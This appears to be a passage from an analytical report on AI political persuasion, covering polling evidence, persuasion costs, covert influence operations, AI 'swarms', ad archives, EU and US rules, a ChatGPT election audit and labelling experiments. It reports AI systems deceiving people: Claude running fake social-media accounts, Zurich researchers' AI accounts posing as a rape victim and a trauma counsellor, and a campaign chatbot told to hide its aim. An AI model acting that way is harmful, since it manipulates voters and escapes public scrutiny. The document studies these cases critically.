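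Polls can miss for many reasons, including who agrees to answer and who turns out to vote. Suppose too few Democrats answered, so that the polls would have underestimated Democrats by five points, but late AI advertisements then moved the result one point towards Republicans. The polls would be off by four points, as they were. They would also be off by four if the original error was four and the advertisements did nothing.

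Timing weakens the inference further. An October poll already reflects any persuasion by August advertisements, and campaigns had spent nearly $80 million by early September. Only persuasion after the last polls would appear as a polling error.

Parties also tend to spend most where they are in trouble, so heavy advertising and bad results can go together even if the advertising helps. The two parties differed in more than their advertisements. Republican strategists were also using AI to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media for trends, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), while Democrats adopted the technology more slowly. Election results also depend on the candidates, the economy and the president's popularity.

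The polls are evidence against a very large effect. If late AI advertisements had moved ten points of support to Republicans, then without them the polls would have underestimated Democrats by 14 points, which is hard to believe. But hardly anyone who studies persuasion expects advertisements to have an effect that large.

The inference is even weaker for chatbots. Parsi's campaign and the Wisconsin group both used them to help Democrats or a liberal judge, so the Republican share of advertising spending doesn't show which side had more of these conversations. The effect of the conversations would have been too small to detect in polls anyway. If 1.7% of voters reply and the chatbot wins over one in ten of them, the candidate gains 0.17 points, less than a twentieth of the polling error. Tadepalli's conclusion that AI persuasion was weak may therefore be right, but the response rates are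 much better evidence for it than the polls.

A campaign could measure the effect by choosing at random whom to text. To detect a gain of 0.17 points, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level and an evenly split vote, it would need to know how this many people voted in each group:

number per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.0017² ≈ 1,360,000

Because ballots are secret, the campaign would have to ask everyone how they voted. A much easier test would randomise only the people who reply. Half would talk to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that only gave voting times and places. The expected difference between the groups is 10 points, and detecting it would take only about 400 people in each. Enough people replied to the Wisconsin campaign for this test, even if only one in ten of them had answered a survey afterwards. The test would show whether the conversations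 changed votes among people willing to have them, and the campaign already knows how many people replied.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

A method with a low response rate can still be inexpensive, because texts are cheap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates, from two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign, that chatbots cost roughly $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But traditional methods are still much easier to scale up, and the researchers concluded that chatbots "do not yet offer substantially greater potential for large-scale persuasion", as quoted in PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*.

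The two findings fit together once cost and reach are separated:

cost per persuaded voter = (cost per text / reply rate + cost per conversation) / share of repliers persuaded

Suppose a text costs 3 cents, a conversation costs 10 cents, 1.7% of people reply, and the chatbot persuades 4% of those who reply. These numbers are invented, except for the reply rate. Each persuaded voter would then cost about $47, less than half the price of traditional methods. But a campaign that texts a million people would spend about $32,000 and persuade only 680 of them. To persuade 100,000 voters, it would need to text 147 million people, far more than live in any state.

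A campaign with $10 million therefore can't buy 200,000 votes at the lower price, because it soon runs out of people who will reply, and texting the rest again costs more for each new conversation. If the reply rate fell to 0.9%, as in Wisconsin, the cost per persuaded voter in this example would rise to $86. A television advertisement costs more per persuaded voter but can reach people who would never answer a text, and those people may talk about it with one another.

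The estimates also depend on how people respond to a chatbot outside a study. Participants knew they were talking to an AI as part of scientific research, which may have made it seem neutral. PsyPost notes that real-world scepticism could reduce the effect. If a campaign's chatbot were half as persuasive as the study's, each persuaded voter would cost twice as much, and most of the estimated range would be above $100.

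### Covert operations

Covert operators have fewer scruples than campaigns and don't need to protect a candidate's name. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from countries including Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures the impact of influence operations, according to Tadepalli.

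Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI, proposed this scale in 2020. It ranks an operation by how far its material travels:

1. It stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. News media outside the platforms repeat it.
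5. Celebrities or politicians amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or to calls for violence.

The operations failed on the scale, which measures something close to onward spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But a score of 1 or 2 does not measure how many people who saw the posts changed their minds. The posts were also mostly public messages from unknown accounts, so their failure is not evidence about tailored conversations.

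The scale can miss operations that engage many users without going viral. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude, its AI model, to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should comment on, like or share real users' posts. Nothing went viral, so the operation would score low. However, its accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, and it seemed to be aiming for long-term engagement instead of a single popular post. Anthropic did not measure whether anyone's views had changed.

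More recently, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts that opposed American export controls and argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a one-line post from a nameless account has ever changed anyone's mind about the subject. That is plausible, but it is an impression. Fake accounts might also work by making a position look common enough that real people feel comfortable repeating it.

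### Manufacturing agreement

Fake popularity is an attempt to supply the visible public support that private messages lack. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* that AI "swarms" could fake popularity far better than earlier bots. A swarm consists of many AI agents, each with a lasting identity and memory. They pursue a common goal, but vary what they write and adapt to how people respond. The researchers' main concern was "synthetic consensus", a false impression that many independent people agree.

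Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text, which made them easy to recognise. A swarm can give each account its own reasons and writing style. For example, a user who complains online about a new cycle lane might get sympathetic replies from a supposed bus driver, a shopkeeper and a parent, who all say they have come to support it. Each reply is tailored to the user, but everyone who reads the thread can see the agreement, so the sender no longer has to choose between tailoring and amplification. The accounts also act as a hidden common source of the kind described earlier, but the sender doesn't have to persuade three real friends first.

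Existing evidence gives some reason to doubt that agreement from strangers would be very persuasive. In the 2010 Facebook experiment, showing users photographs of friends who had voted raised turnout, but showing them a count of all the users who had voted did not detectably raise it. A swarm can easily produce many strangers, but its accounts would have to build relationships for months before they meant as much to a user as a close friend. An operator could try this, since an AI can maintain thousands of such relationships at once. The warning in *Science* mostly describes what such systems could do and does not measure how much a swarm would change opinion.

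Swarms of fake accounts might have more influence when people only want to know what is normal. Residents of Quialana acted differently when they had reason to think their neighbours took violence seriously. Someone who is unsure whether a view is respectable might be similarly affected by seeing a hundred strangers express it. But people can discount agreement online more easily than agreement among a crowd in a cafeteria, and this will become easier still if they learn to expect fake accounts.

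### Attention, trust and hidden success

Several writers give the same explanation for why AI persuades well in experiments but has had little visible effect in practice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon expects these bottlenecks to limit good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a chatbot that could help people stop smoking would still have to get smokers to talk to it.

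Tadepalli adds that experiments remove most of the obstacles a persuader would face. Participants have volunteered their time, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The AI can write long, coherent paragraphs to a reader who trusts it by default, whereas a canvasser has to get someone to listen before making any argument. The eight-week field experiment supports this view, because its covert assistant had weeks of access to users but seldom got them to attend to basic income.

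Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, defines persuasion to include capturing attention, building relationships and creating common knowledge. Experiments with a paid participant and a single conversation don't test these. On this broader definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the median person and the median professional, even though AI beat champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but with moderate uncertainty.

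The Zurich researchers' covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView did find a strong effect in public. Linch reports that their AI accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's real users. Raters hired by OpenAI had earlier placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers on the same forum. The Zurich accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers this more realistic than an ethical experiment, because malicious persuaders would lie too.

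The lies may have overcome distrust, since readers had no reason to discount the accounts as machines. The forum's users were already willing to pay attention, because they post there to hear opposing arguments. The result fits the bottleneck theory quite well. It shows how persuasive AI can be once distrust and inattention are no longer obstacles, but most political persuasion has to reach people who have not asked for it.

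The forum experiment also provides the best example for the opposite reading, that successful covert persuasion would be hard to observe. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment because the researchers told them, which an intelligence agency would not have done. Public reports describe the operations that companies have caught, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. The Breakout Scale can also miss successful persuasion, because it would give the lowest score to an operation that persuaded thousands of people in private conversations if none of them passed the message on.

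The absence of known successes is more reassuring if successes would usually be discovered. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that effective covert AI persuasion is under way. Finding nothing should lower that probability to about 17% if investigators would expose it 80% of the time, but only to about 47% if they would expose it 10% of the time. Nobody has a good estimate of the exposure rate, though it is surely lower for private chats than for public posts.

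However, larger operations are harder to keep secret. If a chatbot wins over one in twenty of the people it talks to, it must talk to a fifth of the electorate to gain one percentage point. Some of those people would take screenshots, as a voter in Wisconsin evidently did, and platforms would notice the traffic. A smaller covert operation could still change the winner of a close local race without showing up in the polls. At the same success rate, it would need 10,000 conversations, about as many as the Wisconsin chatbot had, to win 500 votes.

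## Whether outsiders can see and answer tailored messages

If a chatbot wins 500 votes in a local race by giving voters good reasons, it has done what campaigners are supposed to do. The objection is that only those voters could read the reasons, so nobody else could challenge them. This objection holds even if the voters never share the messages, because unshared messages are the hardest for anyone else to answer.

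### The scrutiny argument

The argument has four steps:

1. When a campaign delivers a message privately, only the campaign and the recipient know what is in it.
2. Rivals can't rebut a message they haven't seen, and journalists can't check it.
3. A campaign that expects no rebuttal has less reason to be accurate.
4. It also has less reason to be consistent, so it can make incompatible promises to different people.

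A candidate for mayor could use tailored messages to promise commuters a wider ring road and promise the people who live beside it that the road will stay as it is. Neither group would object, because neither would know about the other promise. Carrella and colleagues point out that when promises conflict, the candidate can't have meant all of them. *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, by Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues, adds that foreign actors could use the same methods to influence an election.

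The first three steps apply to any private message, even if every recipient gets the same text. Only incompatible promises require the content to differ. Accuracy is a bigger concern with chatbots than with leaflets because chatbots make so many claims. At the accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured when they instructed GPT-4o to supply information, a single conversation would contain nine or ten doubtful claims that no opponent could correct.

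Canvassers have always talked to voters in private too, and could tell different streets different things. But a candidate who wanted a thousand canvassers to make conflicting promises would have to instruct all of them, and any of them could tell a reporter. A campaign that uses an AI system has far fewer potential witnesses, because only a few people need to know the system's instructions.

It is less clear how often this happens. *Are Certain Types of Microtargeting More Acceptable?* (Bon, Dommett and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who doubt that microtargeting is effective or widely practised. It also mentions possible benefits, such as reaching groups that campaigns usually struggle to contact.

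### How likely a leak is

A private message becomes public if a recipient publishes it. If each of n recipients independently has a chance p of doing so, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the result when each recipient has a 1 in 100,000 chance of publishing the message.

| Recipients | Average number of leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
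| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If 1 in 100,000 messages is published, a campaign that writes to a million people is almost certain to see at least one published, while a campaign that writes to a thousand will probably see none. The rate is invented, but it is consistent with the Wisconsin campaign, whose text to more than a million people reached a radio station.

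Leaks are not independent in practice, because once a newspaper has printed one message, other recipients may look for theirs and send them in. A sender can reduce the risk of a leak by writing only to sympathisers, who have less reason to complain.

One leaked message rarely reveals the pattern across all of them. To expose the candidate for mayor, a reporter would need a leak from each group. If the candidate made each promise to half a million people, the chance that both would leak is about 98.7%. But if only 10,000 of the million recipients live beside the road, the chance that any of them publishes the message is only 9.5%, so the contradiction would probably stay hidden even though reporters would have about ten of the other messages. With 500 people in each group, the chance that both promises leak is about 1 in 40,000.

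Even several leaked messages are weak evidence about the ones that stay private. If ten leak and all are accurate, as many as 26% of the rest could still be false, because at that rate a random sample of ten would include no false messages about 5% of the time. Leaks are also not a random sample, since people probably publish the messages that shock them, which would make a campaign look worse than it is.

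Teeny gives the example of a politician who shows each voter a different genuine statement. Every leaked message would be accurate, so only someone who compared many of them could see that the politician was tailoring them.

### What ad archives record and miss

An ad archive could reveal more than leaks because it collects advertisements systematically. On 12 October 2026 the European Commission launched a pilot of a central EU-wide archive. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the archive records who paid for an online political advertisement, how much they spent, where the money came from and whether they used personal data to target it. Entries will also record any use of AI systems to target or deliver the advertisement and include a permanent link to it where one is available, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political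 ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

For now, publishers use the archive voluntarily. Their obligations start when the Commission officially deploys it, and as of mid-October the Commission had not published a deployment date.

An AI that produces countless variants would be a problem for this kind of archive, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because another AI could read a million versions of an advertisement even though no journalist could. Investigators could have a model summarise each message in a sentence, as Argyle and colleagues did, and search the summaries for conflicting promises. The archive would need to hold the full text of every version, because they could not find contradictions from one sample per campaign, or from only the sponsor and the price.

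Chatbot conversations are harder to archive than advertisements. A chatbot's replies don't exist until a voter writes something, so a campaign has nothing to submit in advance. Publishing transcripts afterwards would expose voters' opinions along with the chatbot's arguments. An archive could instead hold the instructions the campaign gave the chatbot. These would show if the campaign had told it to make conflicting promises, but not which false claims the chatbot made up.

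Platforms' archives also leave out much political persuasion. Campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, and a social network's ad archive contains none of them.

### What European law requires

The EU archive is part of Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Every political advertisement must carry a prominent label showing the sponsor, any election the advertisement concerns, and whether the advertiser used targeting. The label must stay in place when the advertisement is passed on.

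This makes a shared advertisement easier to trace, but it doesn't help trace an argument that people pass on in conversation. The regulation also excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity. If conversation caused the spread between neighbourhoods in the Mexican experiment, such a law would have covered almost none of it.

The regulation also limits the data advertisers can use. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* explains that they may target people online only with data they collected from those people, and only with explicit, separate consent for its use in political advertising. Profiling with sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, is illegal. EU data protection law also treats political opinions as sensitive, so the ban covers party preference, the kind of simple fact that was enough to produce the full benefit of tailoring in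 the experiment by Tappin and colleagues. Pulse Z reports that building a legal database of potential voters has become nearly impossible in practice.

It is debatable how far these rules apply to chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) write in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that the regulation does not govern chatbots. That seems true of a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which doesn't answer on behalf of a candidate. It is less clearly true of a campaign's own chatbot, because the regulation defines political advertising as messages a political actor delivers "by any means", including through in-house activities. But the labelling duties fall on firms that publish advertisements as a service, normally for payment. On this reading, a texting company might have to label its messages, while a party running its own chatbot might not.

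The EU's AI Act covers chatbots more directly. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 50 has required providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, a person can know this without knowing what the system is meant to achieve.

### Platforms that stopped selling political advertisements

The largest platforms, including Meta and Google, responded to the regulation by leaving the EU market for political advertising. Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025. Its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty.

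Some advertisements still appeared. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that politicians in Ireland were still advertising on Meta's platforms in September 2026, and that Meta rejects such advertisements when it becomes aware of them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic enforcement failures on social media during Hungary's April 2026 election.

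Critics think the withdrawal has made campaigns harder to scrutinise. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that paid ads were among the few campaign tools that outsiders could trace to a verified sponsor. Influencers and emotionally charged posts, which nobody has to register, still reach millions. The group concludes that outsiders can now see less of online campaigning in Europe than in many other places.

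It also believes the change helped the far-right party AfD in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. The AfD had accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election, so its rivals lost more when the advertisements stopped. But these spending figures don't measure how many votes the advertisements won. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, found that the campaigns in eastern Germany seemed more varied without the advertisements, although the platforms' algorithms had become more important and rewarded populism.

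The withdrawal's effect on scrutiny depends mainly on what campaigns do instead. If they post more in public, rivals can still see the posts and answer them. If they move their money into private texts and chatbots, they may leave no public record. The European Commission met stakeholders on 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the regulation. Its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) describes the meeting as a chance to improve legal clarity and make compliance easier.

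### American rules and company policies

In the United States, disclosure rules have focused on how campaigns make their advertisements. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reports that by October 2024 about two dozen states required some form of label on political advertisements that used AI. Two federal bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, would have introduced similar rules, but Congress did not pass them, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness*.

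Such labels would alert viewers to a fabricated video, but a rival could not use them to find out who had received a private message or whether other people had received a different one.

Chatbot companies also set their own rules. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited political campaigning, and Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibited using its models to target voters. These rules protect voters only if the company notices when a customer breaks them. A campaign can also avoid them by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

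### An audit of ChatGPT before the midterms

Outsiders can examine private conversations if enough users volunteer them. Researchers at Princeton University did this from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the American midterms, with 160 ChatGPT users they recruited in five states with competitive Senate races (Center for Information Technology Policy, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

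The participants installed a browser extension that used their own ChatGPT accounts to ask election questions, such as who someone should vote for in the Texas Senate race if they cared most about the cost of living. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user's earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without being told which were personalised.

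ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary, so the researchers compared the two answers each user got with memory off to measure how much the slant varies by chance. Personalised and unpersonalised answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than this chance variation, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side.

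Judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, as the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. They describe the results as preliminary.

The slant was small, and it favoured the party that each user already supported. That might reinforce people's views, but it would not help a campaign win over opponents. The audit may understate the total effect of personal data, because a model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

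The slant in this audit appeared only when the researchers averaged many answers, so no single answer would have looked suspicious. The same method could reveal a pattern in a campaign's chatbot, but it would be harder to apply because researchers could not recruit from ChatGPT's huge number of users. They would have to find volunteers among the few people who had replied to the campaign's texts, and do so before the election was over.

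### Warnings and labels

Even if outsiders can't see a message, a warning might help the recipient resist it. Carrella and colleagues tested this in three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants. Each participant rated 15 real political advertisements on a five-point scale. Five didn't match the participant's openness to experience, five did, and five matched but came with a pop-up warning. In the later studies, the warning said that the advertisement's style seemed tailored to appeal to them.

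| Study | Advantage of matching advertisements | Reduction due to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The researchers concluded that the warnings had no meaningful effect because, in every study, the 90% confidence interval for the reduction lay within 0.126 points of zero, which they treated as practically no difference. That limit is generous when the whole advantage is only 0.15 to 0.22 points. The warning in the third study removed more than a third of the advantage and still counted as having no meaningful effect. The warnings therefore did not eliminate the advantage, but they may have reduced it somewhat.

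The participants knew that the tailoring relied on surveys they had answered, and they may have minded this less than secret tracking. Carrella and colleagues also suggest that warnings might stop people from clicking on or sharing an advertisement even if they still find it persuasive. That would reduce the advertisement's spread, which the studies did not measure.

Labels that identify a message as AI-generated seem to have very little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin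 of error of just under 2 points. The label also had no significant effect on whether people intended to share the message, so there is no sign that it would slow the message's spread.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels in conversation, which is closer to what Article 50 covers. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The AI was the same for everyone, but the information about it differed:

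- With no label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points.
- With a prominent label identifying the AI, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its aim, it rose by 6.3 points.

These are changes from before to after the conversation, not effects measured against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The differences between the groups are still reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

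The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group without a label, 98% to 99% recognised this. The fuller disclosure gave people new information, and its estimated effect was a reduction in persuasion on all 60 policies in the experiment. It combined the campaign's aim, its method and its intent to conceal the aim, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

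Campaigns would have good reason to resist such a rule, because participants who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A dishonest campaign could report false instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. People might also stop paying attention to the disclosure after seeing it many times.

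Disclosing a chatbot's instructions to voters lets those who read them be wary, but a rival candidate still doesn't know what the chatbot told those voters.

### Public messages from hidden senders

Public messages can escape scrutiny too. Anyone could read the tailored comments that University of Zurich researchers posted on r/ChangeMyView, yet the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

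One of the AI accounts posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Linch. Other users could answer the account's arguments, but they could not see that the identity, which probably made those arguments more convincing, was invented. They also could not see that the same team was running other accounts with different life stories, or that a model had profiled the person the account was replying to.

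In Wisconsin, by contrast, reporters knew which group was behind the chatbot but could not read most of its conversations. To judge a campaign properly, outsiders need to know both what its messages contain and who sent them. An ad archive can provide both for paid advertisements, but it would not have included the Zurich comments because nobody paid to promote them.

The experiment also suggests that making tailored messages public would not fully counter their influence. If a campaign had to post all its chatbot's replies on a public forum, it could still post them from false accounts. Readers would see what looked like many independent people making different arguments, and would have no reason to compare those arguments.

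### What secrecy costs the persuader

A persuader who publishes a message lets opponents rebut it, but also lets supporters repeat it. The earlier formula for total change can include both effects. Let d be the broadcast's direct effect, r its onward rate, and c the share of the total that rebuttals cancel. Then:

change per recipient = d × (1 − c) / (1 − r)

In the earlier example, a broadcast with a direct effect of 3 points and an onward rate of 0.5 produced 6 points of change per recipient, while a private tailored message produced 4 points and went no further. The private message would have the larger effect only if rebuttals cancelled more than a third of the broadcast's effect. But if the onward rate were only 0.1, the broadcast would produce 3.3 points, less than the private message even without rebuttals. A persuader who doesn't know the onward rate can't tell which case applies.

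Rebuttals can also spread the message they criticize, as PolitiFact's article about the Talarico advertisements did. A private message doesn't get this criticism or the extra audience that comes with it.

Secrecy is also risky because voters may punish a campaign they catch hiding something. Bon and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which 86% of Americans did not want political campaigns to tailor advertisements to their interests. In their own survey, people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands generally accepted tailoring by age and gender, but not by sexual orientation. A campaign might therefore lose little support if a message about bus passes for pensioners leaked, but it could lose more than it had won if the message drew on a voter's private life.

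By the leak calculation, this risk is small for a campaign that writes to a thousand people and almost unavoidable for one that writes to a million. A large campaign should expect to defend some of its private messages in public. It would then face criticism without the shared slogan or visible support that a broadcast can provide, though critics might never find its worst messages.

Recipients of a secret message can still repeat its conclusion to their friends, but the campaign can't easily show its supporters how many others there are. It can accept this if it only needs their votes. If it needs them to strike or march together, it has to let them find one another, and its opponents can then see them too.
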